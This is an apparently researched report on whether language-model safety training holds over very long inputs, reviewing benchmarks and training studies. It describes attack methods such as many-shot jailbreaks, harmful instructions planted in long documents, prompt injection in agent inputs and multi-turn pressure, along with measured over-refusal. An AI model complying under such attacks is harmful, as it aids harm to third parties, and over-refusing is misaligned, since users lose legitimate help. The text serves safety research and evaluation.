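# Keeping safety training effective over very long inputs: the approaches being tried and the evidence for each

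## Why might safety training fail on a long input?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, based on the text so far. Its developers train it to decline harmful requests, follow the instructions of whoever deploys it, and otherwise use sound judgement. Much of this safety training has used short exchanges, often a single question and answer. Models now accept inputs as long as several novels, and researchers want to know whether the behaviour learned on short exchanges persists at that length.

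Researchers measure input length in tokens, the units of text a model reads. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a similar estimate of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and it must hold the deployer's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far.

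Context windows have grown from 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to two million in Grok 4 Fast, according to *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how agents behave when their inputs grow. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Several current models have windows of about that size. OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can use up to 922,000. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for all four of its latest models, including the cheapest, Haiku 5.5. Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) also gives up to one million, while the company's *Gemma 4 31B*, whose weights anyone can download, has a limit of 256,000.

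An input is everything in the model's context when it answers, and it is called long when it runs to many thousands of tokens. There is no agreed threshold. Some safety tests described as "long" use about 5,000 tokens and others use several hundred thousand, so a claim that a method works on long inputs means little without the tested length.

### Where long inputs come in a model's training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. It can then continue a passage, but it doesn't consistently answer or decline requests. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and behave safely, usually through a combination of techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the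 model generates its own responses, and a scoring rule or another model rewards the better ones.

Developers normally pretrain on short sequences, which take less compute, then extend the model to long inputs by continuing pretraining on longer sequences, and only afterwards begin post-training. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, followed this order with a family of fully open Swiss models. They widened the window fourfold, to 262,144 tokens, during continued pretraining, and then included a long-input fine-tuning stage in post-training. *Priming* (2026) describes a different order, which fine-tunes at 32,000 tokens, extends the window to 128,000, and finishes with instruction training at the new length. That last step used 3 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for the fine-tuning at 32,000.

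After the extension, sequence lengths often shrink again. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on an open model with 16 billion parameters, gives the length at every stage:

| Stage | Maximum length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,096 |
| Long-input extension | 65,536 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32,768 |
| Preference optimisation | 16,384 |
| Reinforcement learning (generated response) | 16,384 |

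The developers discarded every fine-tuning conversation over 32,768 tokens, so they never fine-tuned this model on a conversation longer than half its context window. They also removed system messages, which usually carry a deployer's standing instructions.

Even these maximum lengths can overstate how long the training texts were, because developers commonly pack several unrelated examples into one sequence to avoid wasting computation. The sequences in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) run to 131,072 tokens, but each consists of separate samples and may not contain a single long conversation. Instella-MoE's extension stage also blocked attention between packed documents and restarted the position count at each one. A 64,000-token sequence made of short documents therefore gives the model no practice at using text 60,000 tokens back.

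Other teams do mix in longer material. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on both regular and longer sequences to keep the long-input ability gained earlier. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning at 64,000 tokens and truncating anything longer. All of these figures cover post-training as a whole, and safety examples may be much shorter than the rest. The figures also come from developers who publish their training recipes, so they may not represent the most capable models, whose makers mostly keep theirs unpublished.

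### What has to hold, and over what kind of input

Here, a model's alignment "holds" on a long input if the model still refuses what it should refuse, still follows its standing instructions, and is not swayed by material in the input that has no authority over it. For example, a customer-service model that must never disclose account details should still follow that rule at the two-hundredth message. A model summarising a contract should not obey an instruction in an appendix to email the contract elsewhere.

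The refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines, only partly measures whether safety training still works on a long input. A model that declines everything past 100,000 tokens has a high refusal rate but is useless at that length. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal and also counts as a failure. An agent may also fail to carry out a harmful task because it has lost track of what it was doing. Hadeliya and colleagues therefore scored refusals and task completion separately. They also point out that an agent can refuse late, after it has already gathered information or called a tool.

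Long inputs come in at least four kinds. Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens*, which announces its million-token context window, gives examples of two. One kind includes whole codebases and thousands of pages of contracts, and the other includes the complete record of a long-running agent.

**A long document** usually arrives in one piece with a question attached. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates cases where the text is harmless but the question is misleading or harmful, cases where someone has planted harmful material in part of the text, and cases where the whole text is harmful. A model could do well on one and badly on another, because spotting a planted passage is partly a search problem and noticing a harmful question is not.

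**A long series of examples** can set a pattern for the model to follow. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. The attack relies on the length of the prompt.

In **a long conversation**, a user can press the same point for hours or move towards a forbidden subject in steps so small that no single message looks alarming. The model's own earlier replies also become part of its input, so a concession it makes at turn 40 is still in the input at turn 90.

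An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line. In **a long agent run**, most of the trajectory (the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results) is text that no user wrote. The standing instructions come at the start, followed by a growing number of web pages, error messages and file contents, any of which might contain an instruction from a stranger. Errors also do more harm, because the agent acts on the world.

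Results for one kind of long input may not carry over to another. Many experiments pad a short task with filler to reach a given length. This isolates the effect of length but leaves out the accumulated history that makes a real conversation or agent run difficult.

### Three candidate explanations

A model may refuse a request in a short prompt but comply with the same request in a long one. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none has been established.

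One possible reason is that safety training contains few long inputs, so the model has never learned what to do on them. Huang and colleagues observe that earlier safety work concentrated on short inputs, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that a long task may fall outside what training covered. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same safety questions and answers, adding long surrounding text for only one copy. If the rarity of long inputs is to blame, that copy should behave better on long tests. A drop in performance just beyond the length of the longest safety example would also support this explanation. A model that had seen no long safety examples but refused just as reliably at 200,000 tokens would be evidence against it. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't firmly establish whether a model would refuse too little or too much outside its training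 range, and Hadeliya and colleagues saw both.

Another explanation is that trained behaviour competes with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights. The training that produced a refusal is fixed, while the prompt can keep adding examples that contradict it. Huang and colleagues credit Anil and colleagues (2024) with first exposing this weakness through many-shot attacks. An experimenter could test the explanation by holding length constant and changing the content. If it is right, harm should rise with the number of bad examples, and an equal amount of harmless text should have little effect. If harmless filler weakens refusals just as much, competition from examples cannot be the main cause.

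Some capability training may make this conflict worse. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning stage meant to make a model base its reasoning on a long input and rely less on what it has memorised. Users want this from a model reading a new technical manual. It is an open question whether the training also makes a model more likely to imitate a prompt full of bad behaviour, since the work concerns capability and not safety.

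The remaining explanation is that safety instructions lose influence with distance. A model uses earlier text through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight when the model computes the next one. An instruction 150,000 tokens back may receive too little weight to govern the current action. Researchers could test this by moving the instruction while keeping everything else the same, or by repeating it near the end and checking whether the behaviour returns. Hadeliya and colleagues ran the first kind of test on GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, using random tokens as filler. The agents' performance on harmful tasks fell faster when the filler came between the task description and their actions than when it came before the description. Hadeliya and colleagues think distance is the likely reason. However, the instruction that faded in this comparison was the harmful request, and another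 experiment is needed to show that a safety instruction fades in the same way.

These explanations overlap. Hadeliya and colleagues note that models rarely attend to very distant tokens during training, so the problem of distance is partly one of rarity. Training on long examples might therefore fix both problems without showing which one caused the failure. Another possibility is that the model gets worse at everything as the input grows. The same two agents also did worse on harmless tasks, so experiments need to include harmless tasks to distinguish a safety failure from a general loss of ability.

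### What long training examples cost

If safety training fails on long inputs at least partly because long examples are rare in it, the obvious remedy is to add more of them. But this is expensive, and computation is only part of the expense.

Standard attention compares each token with every token before it, so an input of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. The LongSafety training set, built by Huang and colleagues, has 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. An example of that length has 82 times as many tokens as a short exchange of 500 tokens, but takes about 6,700 times as many comparisons (about 836 million versus 125,000). The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to length, so total computation increases by a factor of between 82 and 6,700. A person reading 250 words a minute would take about two hours to read the long example and a minute and a half to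 read the short exchange.

Memory is often the first limit developers hit, because training must keep or recompute intermediate results for every token in the sequence. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes training at 64,000 tokens by splitting each sequence across several processors, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and handling one sequence at a time per step. Huang and colleagues used sixteen A100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, to fine-tune models of only 7 or 8 billion parameters. They capped training at 32,000 tokens, below the average length of their examples.

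Huang and colleagues also found it hard to obtain long, thoroughly harmful documents for training, partly because of internet regulation and censorship. They instead joined many harmful dialogues end to end and used crime fiction. Only one of the eight tasks in their training set uses a wholly harmful text. Two doctoral students reviewed just 350 of the 17,000 examples, about 2 per cent, probably because long examples take so much time to read.

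Training a model on long inputs can also damage what it already does well. When Instella-MoE was trained to handle longer inputs, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 77.1 to 62.8. A second stage weighted towards mathematics and code raised that score to 81.5, but the model's average on RULER, a long-input test, then fell from 83.9 to 79.4. Adding safety examples leaves less room for other data in a training mixture that developers already have trouble balancing.

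Researchers have responded in several ways. Some train on long safety examples despite the expense. Others try to get refusals trained on short inputs to hold on longer ones, which is a form of length generalisation. A third group trains models directly against long adversarial prompts, such as many-shot attacks. Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and adds text to the prompt at run time, such as a reminder placed close to the request. For conversations and agents, developers train on long dialogues and whole trajectories. Finally, a separate guard model can classify inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe, but this helps only if the guard can itself process an input of that length.

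## How much safety is lost as inputs get longer?

Published estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to about sixty percentage points. Some of that range comes from real differences between models, but much of it depends on what the experimenters added to the prompt and how they scored the answers. Two studies, one of documents and one of agents, show how much those choices matter.

### Documents with a harmful question attached

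Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built *LongSafety*, a benchmark of 1,543 cases, and ran it on 16 models. This work, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, is separate from Huang and colleagues' training set of the same name. Crowd workers picked a keyword such as "money laundering" or "self-harm", found web documents of at least 3,000 words about it, and wrote three short instructions that might draw an unsafe answer. Lu and colleagues kept the instruction that seemed most likely to succeed. In some cases, the document is ordinary research or journalism and the harm lies in the request. For example, one document analyses the finances of the Dutch cocaine trade, and the instruction is a request for ways to take part in it.

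The documents average 5,424 words (roughly 7,200 tokens), which is long for a safety test but under 1 per cent of a million-token window. Models answer in free text, and an automated evaluator labels each answer safe or unsafe. Huang and colleagues' LongSafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions instead.

Lu and colleagues define two rates. The short safety rate is the share of instructions that a model answers safely with no document attached. For the long safety rate, the model answers each instruction twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A case counts as safe only if both answers are safe:

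long safety rate = cases with two safe answers ÷ all cases

All 16 models had a lower safety rate on long inputs than on short ones, and only the two Claude 3.5 models scored above 55 per cent on long inputs. A model's safety rate on short inputs also poorly predicted its rate on long ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B ranked second of the eight open models on short inputs but seventh on long ones.

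However, the long rate would be lower even if documents had no effect on safety, because a model has one chance to fail on the short test and two on the long test. If documents had no effect and the two answers were independent, a model with a short rate of *p* would have a long rate of *p*². The third column below shows *p*², calculated from the published short rates; the study did not report it.

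| Model | Short rate (%) | Short rate squared (%) | Long rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 13.4 |

If a model's answers to the same request in the two positions were independent, the metric would account for 9 of the 12 points that Haiku lost, all of Mixtral's drop, and only 19 of the 61 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost. The answers probably aren't independent, since a model that declines a request in one position will tend to decline it in the other. The more the answers agree, the less the metric accounts for, so these figures are rough upper limits.

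Llama did become less safe on long inputs, even without assuming independence. It gave at least one unsafe answer in 86.6 per cent of cases. Even if it never gave two in the same case, 43.3 per cent of all its answers were unsafe, compared with 25.8 per cent on short inputs. For Haiku, the same calculation gives a minimum of 11.2 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent on short inputs, which is compatible with hardly any loss. Separate rates for the two positions would give a more precise estimate, but the paper's tables give only the combined rate.

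The rate for short inputs may make models look safer than they are. Summaries and rewrites make up 361 of the 1,543 cases, and some of these can't be done without the document. For example, one instruction is to rewrite an article so that it claims all wars are just. A model given this instruction without the article may ask for the article, which counts as a safe answer even though the model hasn't assessed the request.

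### Length or relevance?

Lu and colleagues ran two further experiments, on models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, to find out what about the documents made the models less safe. In the first, they presented each of 400 instructions alone, with random words, with a document on a different safety issue, and with its original document, keeping the added text the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document, while random words and documents on a different safety issue had similar effects. For the Llama models, though, the choice of text made little difference.

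In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues varied document length. They took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words, cut each document into 100-word paragraphs, ranked the paragraphs by relevance to the safety keyword, and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then barely changed.

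Most of GPT-4o's loss of safety seems to come from having a relevant document in the input at all. If so, training on examples with a page or two of related text might restore much of the lost safety, and examples of 40,000 tokens might add little. Length itself seems more likely to do damage in the Llama models, particularly since their longer inputs contained a smaller proportion of highly relevant text.

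Older models show a similar split. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened the user-supplied harmful text while keeping its meaning almost unchanged. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemma and Vicuna gave slightly fewer harmful responses. A manual check suggested that these models were confused rather than cautious, because some asked the user to stop repeating the material. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave considerably more harmful responses, but only as the text approached the maximum length they accept.

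The position of the harmful instruction may also matter. Lu and colleagues describe two cases, one with Claude 3.5 Haiku and one with Llama-3.1-70B, in which the model complied when the instruction came before the document and answered safely when it came after. They suggest that thousands of intervening tokens distracted the model from the harmfulness of the request. Because the two cases were hand-picked, they don't show how common this is.

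### Agents with padded inputs

Hadeliya and colleagues tested much longer inputs, and agents instead of question-answering models. They started from AgentHarm, a benchmark of 44 multi-step tasks in categories such as fraud and disinformation, which agents carry out with simulated tools. Each task comes in four versions. Hadeliya and colleagues used the easiest, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call, so that poor planning would not be the main cause of failure. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, of four types:

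- random tokens;
- fiction with no connection to the task;
- Wikipedia articles and textbook material related to the task's category;
- descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was told to ignore.

The padding went either before the task description, as if the agent already had a long history, or after it, as if the user had supplied more material. A language model judged whether the agent had refused. A harm score from 0 to 1 measured how much of the harmful task the agent completed. A parallel set of harmless tasks measured general ability.

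The main results come from random tokens placed after the task:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to about 10% or 40% at 200,000 | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
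| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 |

The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the fall in Grok's refusal rate. The abstract reports a fall from about 80 to about 10 per cent at 200,000 tokens, but the results section reports that the rate halved, which would be about 40 per cent. Both are large falls, but an agent that refuses two harmful tasks in five is quite different from one that refuses one in ten, so the 10 per cent figure shouldn't be quoted without the other. The paper also gives two starting points for GPT-4.1-nano's rise, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, and describes DeepSeek's result at 200,000 tokens of padding although it lists that model's context window as 128,000.

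The type of padding mattered for GPT-4.1-nano but made little difference for Grok. On the harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with unrelated fiction, followed by related reading, random tokens, and other task descriptions. Random tokens are therefore a fairly harsh test, and real agents rarely encounter them. Agents' inputs fill up with code and tool output, which Hadeliya and colleagues did not use as padding.

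Late refusals, which follow at least one tool call, also made up a larger share of all refusals as inputs got longer, most clearly for Grok.

Hadeliya and colleagues reached three of the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary that sells access to many companies' models. They could not rule out that a provider's safety filter caused some of the refusals. If such a filter reacts to long or garbled input, the measured shift may be weak evidence about how the model was trained.

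### Refusal when the agent can no longer do the task

The bigger problem in interpreting these results is that the agents were losing the ability to do anything. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks. Its refusal rate fell and its harm score collapsed, so it looks less safe on the first measure and safer on the second. Neither reading is quite right, because an agent that has lost track of its task gives little indication of how a more capable agent with the same safety training would behave.

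A rising refusal rate has the same problem. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the refusals at long lengths had causes other than safety training. An agent that can't find a coherent request might reply that it is unable to help, and a judge could reasonably label that a refusal. Distinguishing such replies from real safety decisions requires knowing how often the agent declines harmless tasks at the same length.

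GPT-4.1-nano is an example of lost ability and extra refusal combining. At 200,000 tokens, its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its starting value, and its score on harmless tasks halved. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95 to about 60 per cent, a factor of 0.63. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.63 gives 0.32, close to the observed third. The calculation is rough because refused runs can earn partial credit and some of the lost ability may itself consist of refusals on harmless tasks. But it suggests that lost ability reduced the harm at least as much as extra refusal did, and the part due to lost ability should not count as safety.

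A partial remedy is to look only at lengths where the agents still work. GPT-4.1-nano's scores on harmless tasks were fairly stable up to 100,000 tokens, while Grok's collapsed mainly between 50,000 and 100,000. At the lengths where each agent still worked, refusal rates were already moving in opposite directions, though less than the headline figures suggest. This stronger evidence supports the claim that padding can shift refusals either way, but not any general estimate of how much safety an agent loses per thousand tokens.

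Newer models handle long inputs better, but they still have trouble with them. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several open models on inputs of 128,000 tokens, and up to 365,000 for some tasks. The leading closed models did quite well on several baseline tasks, but every model's performance dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. The length at which a model starts to fail therefore depends on how difficult the task is. A harmless comparison task has to be about as difficult as the harmful one, because an easier task would overstate how capable the model was during the safety test.

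### Measurements on newer models

The models in the two main studies are old. Lu and colleagues tested models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the newest model in Hadeliya and colleagues' study, Grok 4 Fast, came out in September 2025.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) provide more recent figures in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. They tested 15 models on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with no padding and with 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of book text. In their control condition, the full request appears word for word at a random point in the text, and the input ends with a neutral question asking the model to describe the procedure. The figures below are the percentages of safe responses in that condition.

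| Model | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 96 | 95 |

Nine of the fifteen models responded safely to at least 98 per cent of requests at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash pulls the average down considerably, and the other fourteen average about 97 per cent at both padded lengths. With 100 requests per condition, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, but Flash's 45-point drop is too large to be. Gemini 3 Pro lost only 4 points on the same test, so results for one model may not hold even for another in the same family.

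These losses are far smaller than the ones in *LongSafety*, possibly because the models are newer or because the filler is unrelated to the request, which was the less harmful condition for GPT-4o in Lu and colleagues' experiment. AdvBench requests are also blatant and have been public since 2023, so developers may well have trained against them. Models did much worse on requests they had to piece together from scattered fragments, averaging 55 per cent safe with no padding and 42 per cent at 64,000 tokens.

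Fu and colleagues' scoring also leans towards safe results. An automated judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning that the response fulfilled the harmful request, counted as unsafe. Partial help therefore counted as safe, as did failing to find the request. Fu and colleagues ran a harmless version of the test on the open model GPT-oss-20b. When the request appeared in full, the model handled it correctly 95 per cent of the time with no padding, 90 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 75 per cent at 64,000. The judge scored its responses to the harmful version as safe 99 or 100 per cent of the time throughout. The model may have simply missed the request in some of those safe responses at 64,000 tokens.

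Long adversarial conversations seem to reduce safety more than padding does. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), an adversarial user kept pressing models that had initially refused. Nearly all responses were safe in the opening turns, but the share began to fall around the third or fourth turn and was roughly 45 per cent by the eleventh. After 30 to 40 turns, the user's messages were often harmless, yet the safety of the models' responses did not recover, so the harmfulness of the latest message can't be the whole explanation. The results also do not show that accumulated history is the sole cause, because a persistent user applies pressure as well as adding text.

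None of these studies covers the newest models, such as the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) or the equally recent Anthropic model whose card Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Developers report their tests of a new model in its system card, so a table of refusal rates by input length would naturally go there, but they do not appear to publish one.

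Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful requests separately. It also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. The card's contents list shows a section on long context in the chapter on capabilities. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which covers the next model, also reports single-turn and multi-turn results. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long exchanges about biological weapons, and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. OpenAI's card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection and obeying restrictions.

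Multi-turn tests are not a substitute for long-input tests, because a conversation of twenty short messages can be much shorter than a single attached document. A developer could measure the effect of length by placing the single-turn requests it already uses in inputs of 100,000 and 500,000 tokens, and running harmless requests at the same lengths.

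## Does training on long safety examples work, and must the examples be long?

Models trained on long safety examples score better on a long-input safety test, but nearly all the evidence comes from one group. Huang and colleagues, who built the LongSafety training set, also ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether the examples must be long. They trained two copies of a model on the same safety questions and answers, but attached long texts for only one copy. The copy trained without the long texts improved over three fifths as much as the other.

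### How the training examples are built

Huang and colleagues assembled 17,468 examples for eight tasks. Each example consists of a long text, a question and a safe written answer.

| Where the harm lies | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In the question, with a harmless text | 5 | 9,968 |
| In part of the text | 2 | 5,500 |
| In the whole text | 1 | 2,000 |

For harmful questions, the researchers either searched for texts to go with an existing question or had a language model write a question for an existing text. An earlier paper from the group, *LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), describes several of the tasks in detail. One task places a Wikipedia article on a controversial political topic before a request for reasons to hate it, and another places a chapter of a medical reference book before a question from the US medical licensing examination. The safe answer in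 the medical task is the correct one, because a wrong answer could hurt a patient.

Partly harmful texts are easy to produce in bulk. In one task, Huang and colleagues hide a harmful sentence in an unrelated text and then ask the model about it. To answer safely, the model has to find the sentence and explain that its claim is wrong. In the other task, they scatter one character's crimes and good deeds through a text, and the model has to list only the crimes.

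The wholly harmful texts in the training set are all many-shot prompts, and crime fiction appears only in the test.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each run used 8,000 examples, fewer than half of those available, in 1,000 steps of 8. Inputs were up to 32,000 tokens long.

### What LongSafetyBench counts as safe

Huang and colleagues measure the effect with LongSafetyBench, a set of 1,201 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks. The texts average 41,900 tokens, and in the main tests the researchers cut the middle out of any text longer than 32,000 tokens. Most questions offer four options: one that misses the task, one that fails to find the relevant information, one that recognises the danger but helps anyway, and one that is safe and relevant. The researchers shuffle the options and count the letter to which the model gives the highest probability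 as its answer.

Each choice counts towards two scores. Harm awareness is the share of questions on which the model picks an option that shows awareness of the danger, whether or not that option also helps. The safe-response score is the share on which it picks a safe option. Two of the ten tasks offer only a safe and an unsafe option, so random guessing would give a safe-response score of about 30 per cent.

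Some of the "safe" options are debatable. In one task, the model reads a crime novel and has to say what crime one character committed against another and how. Huang and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it rejects the question as harmful. A literature student could reasonably ask that question, so a model can raise its score on this task by over-refusing. In other tasks, such as listing a character's crimes, refusing is the worst option.

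The benchmark's treatment of hidden sentences is also questionable. GPT-4 Turbo reliably found a sentence recommending a sandwich in a San Francisco park, but when the researchers changed it to recommend robbing a bank, the model became much more likely to reply that the text held no such information. Huang and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore harmful content in long texts. The benchmark gives a model no credit on either score for this reply, although not repeating advice to rob a bank isn't obviously unsafe.

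### Scores before and after training

All six models gave safe responses more often after training. The table shows Huang and colleagues' safe-response scores, in per cent, before and after training for three maximum test input lengths.

| Model | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 64,000 | Up to 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 49.8 → 64.8 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 48.8 → 56.0 | 49.2 → 56.7 |
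| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 48.8 → 52.2 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 40.2 → 46.2 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 37.4 → 44.9 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 44.3 → 51.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |

After the safety training, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 60.7 on the same test. Qwen is still unlikely to be safer than Claude in general. Half of the test's tasks also appear in Qwen's training set, and Claude presumably was not trained on them.

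The average gain was 7.7 points at a limit of 32,000 tokens, 7.8 at 64,000 and 7.7 at 128,000. Since the training examples were no longer than 32,000 tokens, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training generalises to longer inputs. However, each limit is only a maximum text length, and about three fifths of the test texts are no longer than 32,000 tokens, so raising the limit doesn't change them. Most of the models also scored about the same at all three limits before training, so there was little loss for training to repair. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 5 points lower at the longest limit than at the shortest before training but had no such gap afterwards. Scores for only the texts over 64,000 tokens would be a much better test.

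Without further training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6 points higher at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. One possible reason is that cutting the text can remove the sentence a question is about.

Unexpectedly, the six models improved by an average of 11.9 points on the six tasks that Huang and colleagues class as unseen, but by only 1.3 points on the four they class as trained. The published averages add up only if the unseen group includes the many-shot task, for which the training set has 2,000 examples, but that is only one of the six tasks.

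Huang and colleagues treat this as generalisation to new tasks, but the models may instead have learned a broad tendency to choose the refusing or disapproving option. That would help with crime novels and leading questions, where refusing scores well, but it would do little for medical questions and would hurt when the task is to list crimes. The results for Llama-3.2-3B fit this explanation. Its score on wholly harmful texts rose from 35.9 to 49.7, while its score on partly harmful texts fell from 52.5 to 43.5. With 494 questions on partly harmful texts, the 9-point fall is probably not just due to chance.

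There is some evidence that the training did not make the models refuse more in general. After training, all six did slightly or considerably better on LongBench, a test of ordinary questions about long texts, so they were still answering. But Huang and colleagues did not test harmless questions on sensitive subjects, where over-refusal usually appears.

### How many long examples are needed?

Fairly few examples seem to produce most of the gain. The LongSafety preprint reports that scores levelled off after about 400 steps, or 3,200 examples. In the group's 2024 experiment, the timing of the gain varied by model. Huang and colleagues made 11,000 training examples from four tasks and tested two models after 200 and 500 steps. InternLM2.5-7B rose from 43 to 69 per cent safe responses in the first 200 steps and reached 73 per cent by the end. Llama-3-8B rose from 38 to 54 and then to 74 per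 cent, so more than half of its gain came after step 200.

The levelling off may also reflect the data's limited variety more than its quantity. Each task follows a template, so a model probably learns little from the thousandth hidden sentence that it did not learn from the first few hundred. Examples of new kinds of harm could still help.

Comparing the two experiments raises doubts about the benchmark. InternLM2.5-7B gained 30 points in the 2024 experiment but only 6 in the later one, even though the later training set covers twice as many tasks. The 2024 training examples were multiple-choice questions in the same format as the test, while the later examples have written answers. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of steps and how the researchers determined the model's choice, but much of the 30-point gain may come from learning which kind of option to pick.

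The 2024 results for single tasks show the same pattern. Both models' scores on the political task rose from about 20 per cent to 99 or 100 per cent, but Llama-3-8B's score for listing crimes fell from 14 to 1 per cent, even though that task was also in its training data. A developer who wants a model to decline harmful requests in its own words therefore can't tell from these scores how much the training would help. Lu and colleagues' free-text benchmark would be a suitable independent check.

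### The same answers without the long texts

To test whether the length of the examples matters, Huang and colleagues made a version of the training set with shorter examples. They kept the questions and answers and removed the long texts. Where the text was a series of dialogues, they kept only the last dialogue.

Huang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version. In every run, half of the data came from *LongAlign* (2024), a set of 10,000 ordinary tasks about long texts with answers by Claude 2.1, limited to the examples that fit within 32,000 tokens. For each model, the runs therefore all included practice with long inputs and differed only in their safety data. Two further runs used existing short safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

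The table gives safe-response scores on LongSafetyBench and scores on a part of SALAD-Bench made up of short harmful requests strengthened with attack techniques. Higher scores mean safer responses on both.

| Safety data | Llama, long test | Qwen, long test | Llama, short attacks | Qwen, short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2 | 51.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
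| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| LongSafety, shortened | 50.4 | 59.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| LongSafety, full | 54.5 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

Training on a shortened version of the LongSafety set plus general long data produced more than 60 per cent of the full set's gain on the long test. It raised Llama's score by 7.2 points, compared with 11.3 for the full set (64 per cent), and Qwen's by 7.6, compared with 12.2 (62 per cent). Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data plus general long data is not enough to make a model safe on long inputs. That conclusion fits the results for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, which changed the scores by between −0.6 and +3.2 points, better than it fits those for the shortened LongSafety set.

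The results therefore suggest that long safety examples help, but do not show that they are necessary. The choice of questions seems to matter at least as much. Moving from HH-RLHF or BeaverTails to the shortened set added between 4.0 and 8.3 points, and attaching the long texts added another 4.1 for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen.

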